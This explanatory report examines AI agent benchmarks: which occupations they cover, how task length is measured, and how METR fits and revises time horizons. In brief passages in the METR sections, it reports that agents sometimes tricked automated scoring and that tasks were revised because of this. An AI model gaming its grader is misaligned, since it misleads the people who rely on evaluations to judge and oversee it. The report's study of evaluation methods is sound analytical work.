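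The tasks were overwhelmingly in computing and mathematics, mainly programming. That field accounts for 7.6 percent of US employment. Management made up 1.4 percent of the examples, architecture and engineering 0.7 percent, and law 0.3 percent, although most of the work in each field is digital (88 percent in management, 71 percent in architecture and engineering, and 70 percent in law). So the physical nature of much human work doesn't explain why these fields are so rare in the benchmarks. The benchmarks focused heavily on getting information and working with computers, and included very little interaction with other people.

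Wang and colleagues also report a coverage percentage for each benchmark, and nearly all of them convert into whole numbers of O\*NET's 23 job families and 41 activities. A single task is apparently enough for a benchmark to count as covering a family, so the percentages overstate coverage. Even by this loose standard, the 43 benchmarks together cover only 13 of the 23 families.

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) divides digital work more finely, into 55 subfields. The table shows both counts.

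| Benchmark | Job families (of 23) | Work activities (of 41) | Digital subfields (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| OSWorld | 7 | 19 | 5 |
| WebArena | 9 | 18 | 4 |
| Terminal-Bench | 9 | 12 | 6 |
| GDPval | 11 | 24 | 16 |

GDPval has the broadest coverage by every count, but the figures for WebArena differ greatly. Wang and colleagues labelled individual tasks and allowed several labels for each, whereas Sun and colleagues started from the categories that each benchmark publishes, which for WebArena are a handful of websites. Sixteen earlier benchmarks together did not cover 13 of the 55 subfields. Sun and colleagues built their own benchmark around these subfields, so it covers all 55 by design.

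Studies that use the same list of 41 activities can disagree about how many are covered. Wang and colleagues found at least one task for 35 of them. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) assigned 452 benchmarks of all kinds to the same activities and found none for 17, all physical or managerial. It lists only two benchmarks for developing objectives and strategies, and one is the bar exam for lawyers. A model can pass that exam without setting an objective for anyone, so a benchmark assigned to an activity can be relevant to it without including it.

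### What do people use agents for?

If agents are mostly used for programming, benchmarks made up mostly of programming tasks might represent their real use quite well. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 tools published for the Model Context Protocol between November 2024 and February 2026. Software development accounted for 67 percent of the tools and 90 percent of downloads. That is a very strong lean towards programming, although downloads don't show whether an agent ever called the tool, and public repositories miss software that companies build for their own use.

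Ordinary chatbot use is less concentrated in coding. In its March Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) put computing and mathematical tasks at 35 percent of conversations on Claude.ai and noted that coding was moving from there to its API. Somerstep and colleagues found that, in older ChatGPT conversations, use was also common in the arts, business and finance. But AI use rarely extended across a whole job, with only 0.4 percent of occupations showing it in at least three quarters of their tasks.

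People have also begun to write agent instructions for a much wider range of work. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) matched "skills", reusable instructions shared on GitHub, with tasks in 748 occupations. Most contributors were technical early adopters, but the skills they shared spanned nearly the full range of occupations.

Records of how people use agents aren't enough to decide what a benchmark should contain, because people use agents where agents already work well. A hospital or law firm deciding whether to adopt an agent needs tests from the areas where use is still low. Some of those areas lack tools for agents to use. Somerstep and colleagues found that public tool servers covered at most 33 percent of the types of software that O\*NET lists for occupations, so a benchmark built only on those servers would leave out much of the software people use at work.

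### Why checkable tasks dominate

Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance mainly to convenience. Benchmark developers favour work that is easy to describe in a written instruction and easy for a program to check. Code meets both conditions, since a problem report can serve as the instruction and the project's tests as the check. Public repositories also hold thousands of ready-made examples, and the people who build benchmarks are often programmers, so ease of checking is probably not the only cause.

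This selection also happens within a profession, as the admission rules for Agents' Last Exam show. More than 250 experts contributed to it, many submitting projects that had taken days or weeks. The rules reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" because it has no objective target. They accept a task to reproduce an existing game in a particular program, because a script can compare the maps, characters and events with the original. The accepted task still needs considerable skill, but the agent no longer has to decide what would make a good game. τ-bench also had to reword each request until only one final state was correct.

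Tasks chosen because their results can be checked are likely to have clear goals and fixed inputs. Wang and colleagues say that management work often has neither, citing ambiguous objectives and results that are hard to verify until much later. A high score on checkable tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent can choose a sensible goal or notice that a client has asked for the wrong thing.

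Checking the result doesn't always show whether the agent used the intended tools. In 34 percent of the public tasks in Agents' Last Exam, the main tool is a graphical program, but agents often avoided it and wrote scripts instead. That may be a good way to work, but it means that a benchmark's list of applications can overstate how much the score reflects using them.

### What GDPval adds and leaves out

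GDPval covers a much wider range of work. According to Somerstep and colleagues, it has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Each task requires a finished product, which human experts compare with an expert's own work. The tasks therefore don't need a single correct answer, so GDPval can include work that a final-state check would exclude. In some occupations, models beat the experts more than half the time.

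It still omits most occupations, covering only 44 of the roughly 1,000 in O\*NET. Sun and colleagues found that it had tasks for only 16 of their 55 digital subfields, compared with 14 for the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects. Grading the finished product also reveals little about the work around it, such as finding out what a client wants or getting a colleague to supply a missing figure. If a model wins half the time, graders prefer its work to the expert's in half of the comparisons, but the win rate doesn't show how many of the losing entries a client could have used.

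Human grading is expensive too, which makes it hard to test every new model. Agents' Last Exam tries to get similar breadth with automatic scoring, but this requires the filtering described above. In mid-2026 its best configuration, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness, fully passed 24.0 percent of tasks, although the same pairing scored 82 percent on Terminal-Bench. The tasks are longer and harder as well as more varied, so, as with τᶜ-Bench, the gap can't be attributed to coverage alone. The differences between fields are more informative. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 both averaged roughly 55 to 85 percent of the available points in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, but under 25 percent in education. Some of that difference may be because the education tasks are harder.

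Other new tests go deeper into a few professions. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* leaderboard for investment banking, corporate law and management consulting ranks Claude Sonnet 5.5 first with 75.5 percent, and Opus 5.5 scores 73.5 percent. Independent testers have also shifted toward professional work. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists three tests of knowledge work and two of coding in its main index, and it has moved the phone-support part of τ²-Bench to its list of legacy tests. It lists GDPval as an additional test outside the main index.

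Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that it is a mistake to choose a benchmark's fields by their share of GDP or by O\*NET. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from sectors that can profit most from the best models, so their benchmark covers eleven fields, including chip design, biology and law, and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. This is a reasonable way to track the most capable models if their revenue forecast is right, but it doesn't show how well models perform in the omitted fields.

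The choice of fields affects which model looks best. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, published on November 26, GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first overall across eleven fields but does badly at software engineering. A buyer who looked only at coding benchmarks could have passed it over.

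## How long are the tasks?

A benchmark can draw tasks from many professions and still leave out sustained work if each task takes only a few minutes. *Task length* normally means the time a skilled person needs to complete the task. Developers also measure length in tool calls, tokens or the agent's running time, and a task that is long by one measure can be short by another.

### Six measures of length

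*Human working time* is how long a skilled person takes to do the task. *Tool calls* count the agent's actions, while *turns* count how often it looks at the results and decides what to do next. An agent can make several calls in one turn. *Tokens* measure how much text the model reads or writes. *Running time* is how long the agent takes by the clock, which depends partly on the computers running the model. *Simulated calendar time* is how much time passes inside the environment. In Vending-Bench 2, from Andon Labs, an agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year, but the software can move the date forward as fast as the agent works.

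A task's length can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured by running time or human working time. At the payments company Stripe, Claude Fable 5 made a change throughout a codebase of 50 million lines. According to Anthropic, this took a day, whereas a whole team would have needed more than two months to do it by hand, which amounts to many months of human working time. The figure for the team is Stripe's estimate, since no team did the work.

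The number of calls, turns and tokens a task takes also depends on the agent. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran several agents on the same 108 desktop tasks. The table shows averages per task.

| Agent | Tool calls | Turns | Output tokens | Tasks fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 150 | 95 | 37,000 | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, calls in batches | 482 | 103 | 224,000 | 20.6% |
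| Claude Opus 4.8, one call at a time | 191 | 191 | 260,000 | 18.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one call at a time | 318 | 318 | 151,000 | 13.9% |

The benchmark's tasks are described as needing 318 tool calls on average, but that figure is for Opus 4.7 in one setting. When Opus 4.8 could send calls in batches, it made two and a half times as many calls, in about half as many turns, as when it could not.

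More steps don't necessarily mean more work, either. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), another desktop benchmark, reports that Claude Opus 5 sometimes continued for more than 50 steps after finishing everything the task required. The number of steps is also a poor guide to how long a task takes people. In *OS-Omni* (2026), which covers five operating systems, the average macOS task took people 89 steps and 165 seconds, while the average Android task took 46 steps and 207 seconds. Slow-loading apps and the need to check results add time without adding steps.

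A faster model shortens a task's running time without making the task any easier for a person. OpenAI estimated from simulations that GPT-6 Astra would take about 40 minutes per OSWorld 2.0 task and GPT-5.6 Sol about 75, although Astra scored higher.

### Typical lengths

Human working time is the most useful measure for comparing benchmarks because it doesn't change with each new model. The table marks which figures come from timing people and which are estimates.

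| Benchmark | Human time per task | Timed or estimated | Calls or steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, single-function items | seconds | estimated | 1 call |
| τ²-Bench, airline and retail | — | — | 3 to 5 calls in the reference solution |
| WebArena | median 35 seconds | timed, on a sample | — |
| OSWorld | median 112 seconds | timed | about 30 agent steps |
| OS-Omni | mean 201 seconds | timed | 68 human steps |
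| GAIA | 6 to 17 minutes, by difficulty level | timed by the annotators themselves | — |
| Toolathlon | — | — | about 20 turns for the best 2025 model |
| SWE-bench Verified | 91% of tasks under an hour | estimated | — |
| OSWorld 2.0 | median 1.6 hours | estimated | 95 to 327 turns, depending on the agent |
| GDPval | mean of about 7 hours | estimated by the experts | — |

For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI asked annotators how long a developer would need to work out and write each fix. They estimated under 15 minutes for about 39 percent of the 500 tasks, 15 minutes to an hour for 52 percent, one to four hours for 8 percent, and more than four hours for only three tasks. Claude Opus 5's score of 96.0 percent in July therefore mainly reflects tasks estimated to take less than an hour. It must also have solved more than half of the 45 tasks estimated to take longer, because it failed only about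 20 tasks in total.

### OSWorld 2.0

Agents have little left to gain on the two-minute tasks of the original OSWorld. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) reported in November that an agent using Claude Opus 5 scored 93.5 percent on the corrected version. Anthropic's agent had scored 83.4 percent with the same model and the same 100-step limit, so the newer harness added about ten points.

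OSWorld 2.0 has 108 much longer tasks. Yuan and colleagues wanted tasks that are hard because their steps depend on one another, and rejected ones that only repeat an operation or combine unrelated jobs. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim for a conference and a talk at Stanford. The account codes are in a policy document, the receipts in an email inbox, and the charges in a bank account. The claimant's employee number appears only in an earlier claim. One Airbnb receipt lists a nightly rate, a service fee and taxes before the total of $2,353.99, and the agent has to pick the right figure.

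Yuan and colleagues describe a run in which the agent read the account codes at step 9, found the employee number at step 139, checked the bank charges at step 249 and submitted the claim at step 492. It earned 76 percent of the available credit. It had entered a wrong location for a daily allowance and left some images out of the attachments.

The benchmark uses 31 self-hosted websites, including email, banking and team chat, to prevent unintended changes between runs. Ten tasks include a planned change. For example, while an agent is working through purchase orders, a chat message overrides one of the rules it has been following. In six tasks, the agent should notice that something is missing or inconsistent and ask a simulated user about it.

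A final-state check awards credit for about 27 separate requirements per task. Programs check most of them, and a language model decides 11.5 percent of the total score. Two people completed each task before release to confirm that it was solvable.

The tasks probably resemble professional work less closely than they seem to. About 90 percent came from a small group of trained annotators, who learned each field from tutorials, documentation and their own experiments with the software. Interviews with practitioners produced good ideas but cost too much to use widely.

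The benchmark reports both the share of tasks fully completed and a *partial score*, the average share of credit earned. In July, Anthropic reported partial scores of 55.7 percent for Opus 4.8 and 70.6 percent for Opus 5. The benchmark started with much more room for improvement in full completions than in partial scores.

| Model | Test version | Partial score | Fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|
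| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.0 | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 77.7% | 44.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.0, offline tasks | 72.6% | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.1, offline tasks | 79.5% | — |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.1, offline tasks | 81.5% | — |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1, offline tasks | 87.2% | — |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.1, offline tasks | 89.3% | — |

In late October, the Opus 5 result led the leaderboard in *OSWorld 2.0* from Snorkel AI, a data company that helped develop the benchmark. Another entry on that leaderboard, for the same model at the same effort setting, lists only 31.4 percent of tasks as fully completed. Steel.dev, which tracks published scores, warns that the benchmark's June and August releases differ in tasks and grading, which may explain some of the gap.

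The version 2.1 scores come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) and cover only tasks that work without internet access. GPT-6 Astra scored about seven points higher on these tasks than on the offline tasks in version 2.0, so better models don't account for all of the recent rise.

Fable 5.2 could have left many tasks unfinished despite its partial-credit score of 89.3 percent. Opus 5 lost about 40 percent of the credit on the average task it didn't complete. If Fable 5.2 lost the same share on its unfinished tasks, it completed about 73 percent of the set. If it lost only 20 percent, it completed about 47 percent.

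Yuan and colleagues also broke down four earlier models' results by task length. GPT-5.5 fully completed 14 of the 70 tasks with estimated human times under 137 minutes, but only 1 of the 38 longer ones. None of the four models completed any of the 17 longest tasks, which start at 163 minutes. The drop is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but those models are no longer the best. Opus 5's 44.3 percent is about 48 tasks. These could all be among the 70 shorter ones, so we can't tell from its total whether it can finish the longest.

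The 500-step limit may have held some agents back. Opus 4.7 ran short of steps or time on 26 tasks. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, it completed 4.6 percent of tasks with 150 steps, the smallest budget, and 13.9 percent with 500. GPT-5.5 completed 13 percent with either budget.

### How human times are collected

The most direct way to measure a task's length is to pay people to do it and time them. METR, a research organization that tests AI agents, hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that these professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents and work as fast as they can. METR then takes the *geometric mean* of the times for successful attempts, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average does. For times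 of two and eight hours, the geometric mean is the square root of 2 × 8, or four hours.

These times probably overstate how long the tasks would take in ordinary professional work. The people METR hires have never seen the project, whereas an employee already knows the code and remembers earlier decisions. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who knows the project might need much less time.

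Leaving out failed attempts, by contrast, lowers the recorded time. If a third person works on the same task for twelve hours and gives up, the recorded time stays at four hours. Counting the failure as twelve hours would raise it to 5.8 hours, which would still be too low because this person would have needed more than twelve hours to succeed. The bias is likely to be worst on hard tasks, where more people give up.

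METR has no reliable times for some tasks, so it uses expert estimates or the time its quality checks took. Timing people becomes more expensive as tasks get longer, so the longest tasks are the most likely to depend on estimates. In OSWorld 2.0, two annotators each chose a range for every task, such as 10 to 30 minutes or 2 to 5 hours. Yuan and colleagues took the middle of each range and then the geometric mean of the two. If one annotator chose 2 to 5 hours and the other 1 to 2, the task would be recorded as about 2.3 hours long, although the two ranges together span one to five hours. The claim that the new tasks are 48 times as long as the old ones is therefore based on comparing estimates with measured times.

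Even an accurate measure of how long a task takes a person can be a poor guide to how hard it is for an agent. Of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that should take a person less than half an hour, only 11 percent were easy for the agents, and 44 percent were hard. One of these tasks requires closing a pop-up that drifts across the screen. A person can do this easily, but an agent works from a screenshot, and the pop-up has moved by the time the agent clicks.

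### Why many short tasks don't make a long one

METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. A thousand people could each solve one within the hour, and an agent could start each problem afresh, without a mistake in one affecting the next. Searching ten million words for a single fact is similar, because many readers could divide up the text.

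A task counts as long here when later steps depend on earlier ones. METR's example is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Adding people doesn't help much, since nobody can start on the fifth problem before the fourth repair has revealed it. The agent has to keep track of what it has learned, and an early mistake can spoil hours of later work.

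Many real jobs combine work that can be done in parallel with work that can't. An analyst might read ten documents for half an hour each, then spend two hours reconciling them in a report. That is seven hours of work, but it would take only two and a half hours if ten people did the reading at the same time. *OS-Marathon* (2026) tests work of this kind, such as turning a pile of receipts into an expense report. Adding receipts makes the job longer mostly through repetition, but the agent still has to work out for itself how to structure the report and divide up the work.

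Developers can't distinguish these cases by human working time alone, so they also need to show how a task's steps are connected. Tasks in *OSWorld-Pro* average 9.2 subgoals, which the agent must complete in order. Its paper contrasts them with the tasks in ChainWorld, which joins loosely connected OSWorld tasks into longer sequences. Opus 5 scored 75.7 percent on OSWorld-Pro and 83.4 percent on the original OSWorld, though the new tasks also use more applications and less familiar ones.

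Even when later parts of a task depend on earlier ones, the scoring method can weaken the test of that dependence. In a talk published in Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), Yuan explained that the benchmark grades each requirement separately from the final state. An agent can get an early part wrong and still earn credit for later ones. Full completion is therefore better evidence of an agent's ability to finish a long chain of work than a partial score is.

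## What is a time horizon, and what happens when the long tasks run out?

METR rates both tasks and agents by human working time, a scale that covers anything from a one-minute lookup to a day of programming. An agent's *time horizon* is the task length at which a fitted curve predicts it will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50 or 80 percent. METR has published horizons since March 2025, and its chart of them against model release dates is among the most widely shared pictures of AI progress. By early 2026 the best models could do most of the long tasks used for that chart, which made their horizons very hard to estimate.

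### From timed tasks to a curve

METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The set it used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks. Of these, 66 are very short software tasks, 157 come from a collection called HCAST, and five are machine-learning problems from RE-Bench, in which the agent has to make a program perform as well as possible. Each task has a measured or estimated time that a human needs to complete it.

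The agent then attempts every task six to eight times, within a limit on tokens and time, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Language models and keyword searches flag attempts in which the agent may have tricked the scoring. Several people review the flagged attempts and change the result where necessary. METR also checks whether the agent had enough tokens. All this takes at least one to two weeks per model.

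The last step is to fit a *logistic curve*, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100 percent on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. In a research note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) sets out the formula, which is equivalent to:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b · log₂(h/t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, and h is the 50 percent horizon. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and p is one half. The slope b determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

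METR fits h and b separately for each agent, choosing the values that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Some tasks are close variants of one another, so METR gives less weight to each task in a large family. A family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones. For the confidence interval, METR redraws the families, tasks and attempts at random many times and refits the curve each time.

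### An agent with a two-hour horizon

An agent might have a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. Its *odds* of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Each time the task length doubles, the odds shrink by a factor of e^0.6, or 1.82, so they fall from 1 at 2 hours to 0.55 at 4 hours and 0.30 at 8 hours. Odds of 0.30 correspond to a success rate of 23 percent.

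| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |
| 16 hours | 14% |

The 80 percent horizon is the length at which the odds are 4. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386, and dividing it by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the task has to be 2.31 doublings shorter than 2 hours. That is about 24 minutes. For any success rate q, the horizon is:

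h(q) = h / 2^(ln(q/(1 − q)) / b)

If the slope were 1 instead of 0.6, the 50 percent horizon would still be 2 hours, but the 80 percent horizon would be 46 minutes. Two agents can therefore have the same 50 percent horizon while one of them is much more reliable on short tasks.

For the original agent, the same formula gives a 99 percent horizon of about 36 seconds. METR doesn't publish horizons at that level because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result completely.

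The 2 hours in a 2-hour horizon is the time the tasks take people, not the time the agent spends working. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The agent's even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and its chance on any one of them may be much higher or lower. METR puts GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes and reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third and has mixed results on the rest.

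In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83 percent of cases, a model's repeated attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed. If each attempt had succeeded independently at the rate the curve predicts, the figure would have been only about 60 percent. So the time a task takes humans leaves out much of what makes it easy or hard for a given model, and a model that fails a task will often fail it again.

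### The January 2026 revision

The first set, now called TH1, had 170 tasks, only 14 of which took people eight hours or more. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, describes a larger set, TH1.1. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because a description was confusing or an agent could easily trick the scoring. The new set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them. The other 26 have estimated times.

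METR re-estimated 14 models. The table gives some of the results as published in January, in minutes, with 95 percent intervals for the strongest model.

| Model | TH1 horizon | TH1.1 horizon | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) | +11% |

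Estimates for older models went down and estimates for newer ones went up, which made the trend steeper. For models released since 2023, the *doubling time*, or how long the best horizon takes to double, fell from 165 days to 131. Horizons would grow about 4.6-fold in a year at the old rate and about 6.9-fold at the new one. The two estimates use slightly different groups of models, but most of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty because it had no strict rule for selecting them.

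METR had also moved its tests to different software, so it ran three models on the new tasks in both the old and new software. The horizons barely differed, and for o3 they were 116 and 119 minutes.

The longer-term doubling time, measured from 2019, stayed at 196 days when METR combined its new estimates with the old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which it didn't retest.

The extra long tasks made the estimates more precise, but the improvement lasted only about three weeks. The upper limit for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times its estimate under TH1 and 2.3 times under TH1.1.

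### When a model passes most of the long tasks

In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 percent time horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95 percent interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, describes its benchmark as nearly saturated and doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

A simplified case shows why the interval is so wide. Suppose an agent attempts 31 tasks that each take people eight hours, and its fitted curve has a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length. If it passes 20, the curve reaches 50 percent at about 16 hours. If it passes 23, the curve reaches 50 percent at about 27 hours, so three more passes add 11 hours to the horizon. With 23 passes and a shallower slope of 0.4, the horizon is 50 hours. Every task in this example is the same length, so the results can't show which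 slope is right. METR's real task set includes longer tasks, but none over 30 hours and few near that length.

METR (2026) acknowledged in its February progress report that most tasks in the original calculation took people eight hours or less, and that it would have to build much longer ones.

As the long tasks ran out, small choices in the analysis also began to affect the estimates. On March 3, METR corrected a penalty in its fitting procedure that had made every curve slightly too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent and had less effect on earlier models.

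Opus 4.6's horizon also depends on its performance on trivial tasks. METR replaced all of its failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes and fitted the curve again. This hypothetical agent was strictly better than the real one, yet its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so a few real ones make the fitted curve shallower. Without them, the curve can be steeper and drop to 50 percent sooner. The 80 percent horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours, as one would expect of a better agent.

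METR tried about ten other ways of fitting the same results. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50 percent horizon by up to 35 percent and raised the 80 percent horizon by up to 100 percent. The version that best predicted results on unseen tasks gave all models the same slope, which suggests that there is too little data to estimate a separate slope for each one.

Leaving out the 34 tasks with public descriptions had an even larger effect, cutting Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. For most other models, the 50 percent horizon changed by only 5 to 10 percent. Nearly all of the difference came from the RE-Bench problems. Opus 4.5 never succeeded on one of them and succeeded 25 percent of the time on another, while Opus 4.6 always succeeded on both. METR thinks a handful of tasks can now move a model's horizon by hours. That explanation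 fits the evidence better than memorized answers do, since Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 also did well on other optimization problems.

On May 8, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite."

The interval overstates the doubt about whether Opus 4.6 is better than Opus 4.5. Its lower end, 5.3 hours, is about the same as the estimate for Opus 4.5, so the intervals alone can't rule out a tie. But both models attempted the same tasks, and Opus 4.6 made clear gains on individual tasks, such as those from RE-Bench. A saturated set of tasks can show that a model has improved even when it can't show by how much. In January, Cotra predicted that the best horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026. After Opus 4.6, she concluded that this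 was much too conservative, despite the noise.

### Tasks as long as a working week

METR published its larger update on November 20 as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new set adds more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. Horizons continue to grow exponentially, though models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

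*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The working-week figure presumably refers to a 50 percent success rate. If it means 40 hours, it is more than three times the estimate for Opus 4.6 and equal to the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast.

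The new figure also fits the earlier trend. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months, the best horizon would have reached 40 hours in August. This is only a loose check, because the two figures come from different sets of tasks and the starting point is so uncertain.

Whether 3.6 months marks an acceleration depends on the earlier figure chosen for comparison.

| Task set | Models released | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
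|---|---|---|---|
| TH1 | since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| TH1 | since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| TH1 | since 2024 | 109 days | 10-fold |
| TH1.1 | since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| TH1.1 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 update | — | 3.6 months (about 110 days) | 10-fold |

The latest doubling time is shorter than the 131 days METR found for models since 2023 and longer than the 89 days it found for models since 2024. Horizons are clearly growing faster than they did from 2019 to 2025 as a whole, but these figures provide no good evidence that growth sped up again during 2026.

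### Ten times longer is not always ten times harder

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the 228 tasks of TH1.1. They replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a curve that could take any smooth shape as long as it never fell, and they used the same curve for all 26 models. The fitted curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes.

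In that region, a task that takes a person 25 minutes is barely harder for a model than one that takes 3, so a small gain in ability can move a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30. Moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger gain, but both are tenfold increases and have the same height on METR's chart.

The flexible curve predicted held-out results better than METR's on all twelve measures Nguyen and Fithian used. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. Some of their new estimates fell outside METR's 95 percent intervals. The old and new curves were almost identical for the strongest models, so this criticism affects the earlier part of the chart more than the recent part.

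Nguyen and Fithian also don't dispute the exponential growth. They calculated an ability score for each model without converting task difficulty into minutes, and once rescaled, the scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. METR's numbers may therefore be a good measure of ability at software tasks even where the lengths in minutes are inaccurate.

METR had already tried flexible curves, but it fitted a separate one to each model, and these did not beat its simpler method. A single curve shared by all the models can be fitted to far more data. When questioned about the shape of the curve, METR generally replies that reasonable alternatives mostly give estimates inside the published intervals, which are very wide. This is fair for the newest models but doesn't cover the GPT-4-era estimates that moved outside the intervals.

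The finding matters most for longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian warn against assuming that the straight line continues beyond a day. If difficulty were flat between 20 and 80 hours, a slightly better model could quadruple its horizon, and the chart would show a sudden burst of progress. If difficulty rose steeply there, steady progress would look like a slowdown. They recommend publishing the relation between human time and difficulty with every set of horizons, so readers can see which jumps are large.

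### Errors in the human times

The curve also treats every task's length as exact. Nguyen and Fithian found that 29 percent of the 228 lengths are expert estimates, but the share is 84 percent for tasks of eight hours or more, so the lengths that matter most for the best models are the least certain.

METR measured the size of these errors by comparing different people's times on the same task and comparing estimates with times people later recorded. About 80 percent of individual times were within a factor of three of the task's true length, and about 80 percent of estimates were within a factor of four. A task estimated at 16 hours could easily take anywhere from 4 to 64 hours.

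Random errors of this kind probably make the best models' 50 percent horizons too high. The tasks at the top of the list are there partly because someone overestimated their lengths, so they are probably shorter than listed. To estimate the effect on horizons, METR added extra random error to the lengths, recorded how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to a case with no error. This suggested lowering the best models' 50 percent horizons by about 30 percent, though METR couldn't rule out anything from no reduction to 60 percent. A cruder test, which counted every task over 8 hours as exactly 8 hours long, lowered recent horizons by only 10 to 15 percent.

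The recorded times also leave out failed human attempts, which makes models' horizons look shorter than they are. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, took these attempts into account, horizons rose by 28 to 47 percent. Combining that with METR's 30 percent reduction would put a model between 10 percent below and 3 percent above its published horizon. The two corrections come from different analyses and each is uncertain, so this range is not a corrected estimate.

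The doubling time is much more robust. ErnestScribbler found that it changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, even though a consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If every recorded time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, so the line on the chart moves up but its slope stays the same.

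Only an error that changes with task length or difficulty can alter the slope. ErnestScribbler identifies a possible error of this kind, which can't be tested with the published data. METR may have given its harder tasks to more capable people, who would finish them faster than its other experts. The recorded times for the longest tasks would then be too short compared with the rest, and horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

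### The choice of tasks and fields

*How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post by the LessWrong user shash42, argues that too few tasks determine a horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet never succeeded on tasks of two to four hours, but the post points out that there were only six tasks in that range, most from cybersecurity contests. It suggests that Anthropic may have held back on cybersecurity training for safety reasons, in which case the model's horizon partly reflected company policy. A developer could also raise a model's horizon by training it on such contests.

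METR largely accepts the general point. It considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its estimates, larger than any choice of statistical method and often a factor of two in either direction. For example, the January revision, which added more tasks, raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55 percent. METR's intervals account for chance in which tasks of a given kind end up in the set, but they can't account for kinds of task that the set doesn't contain.

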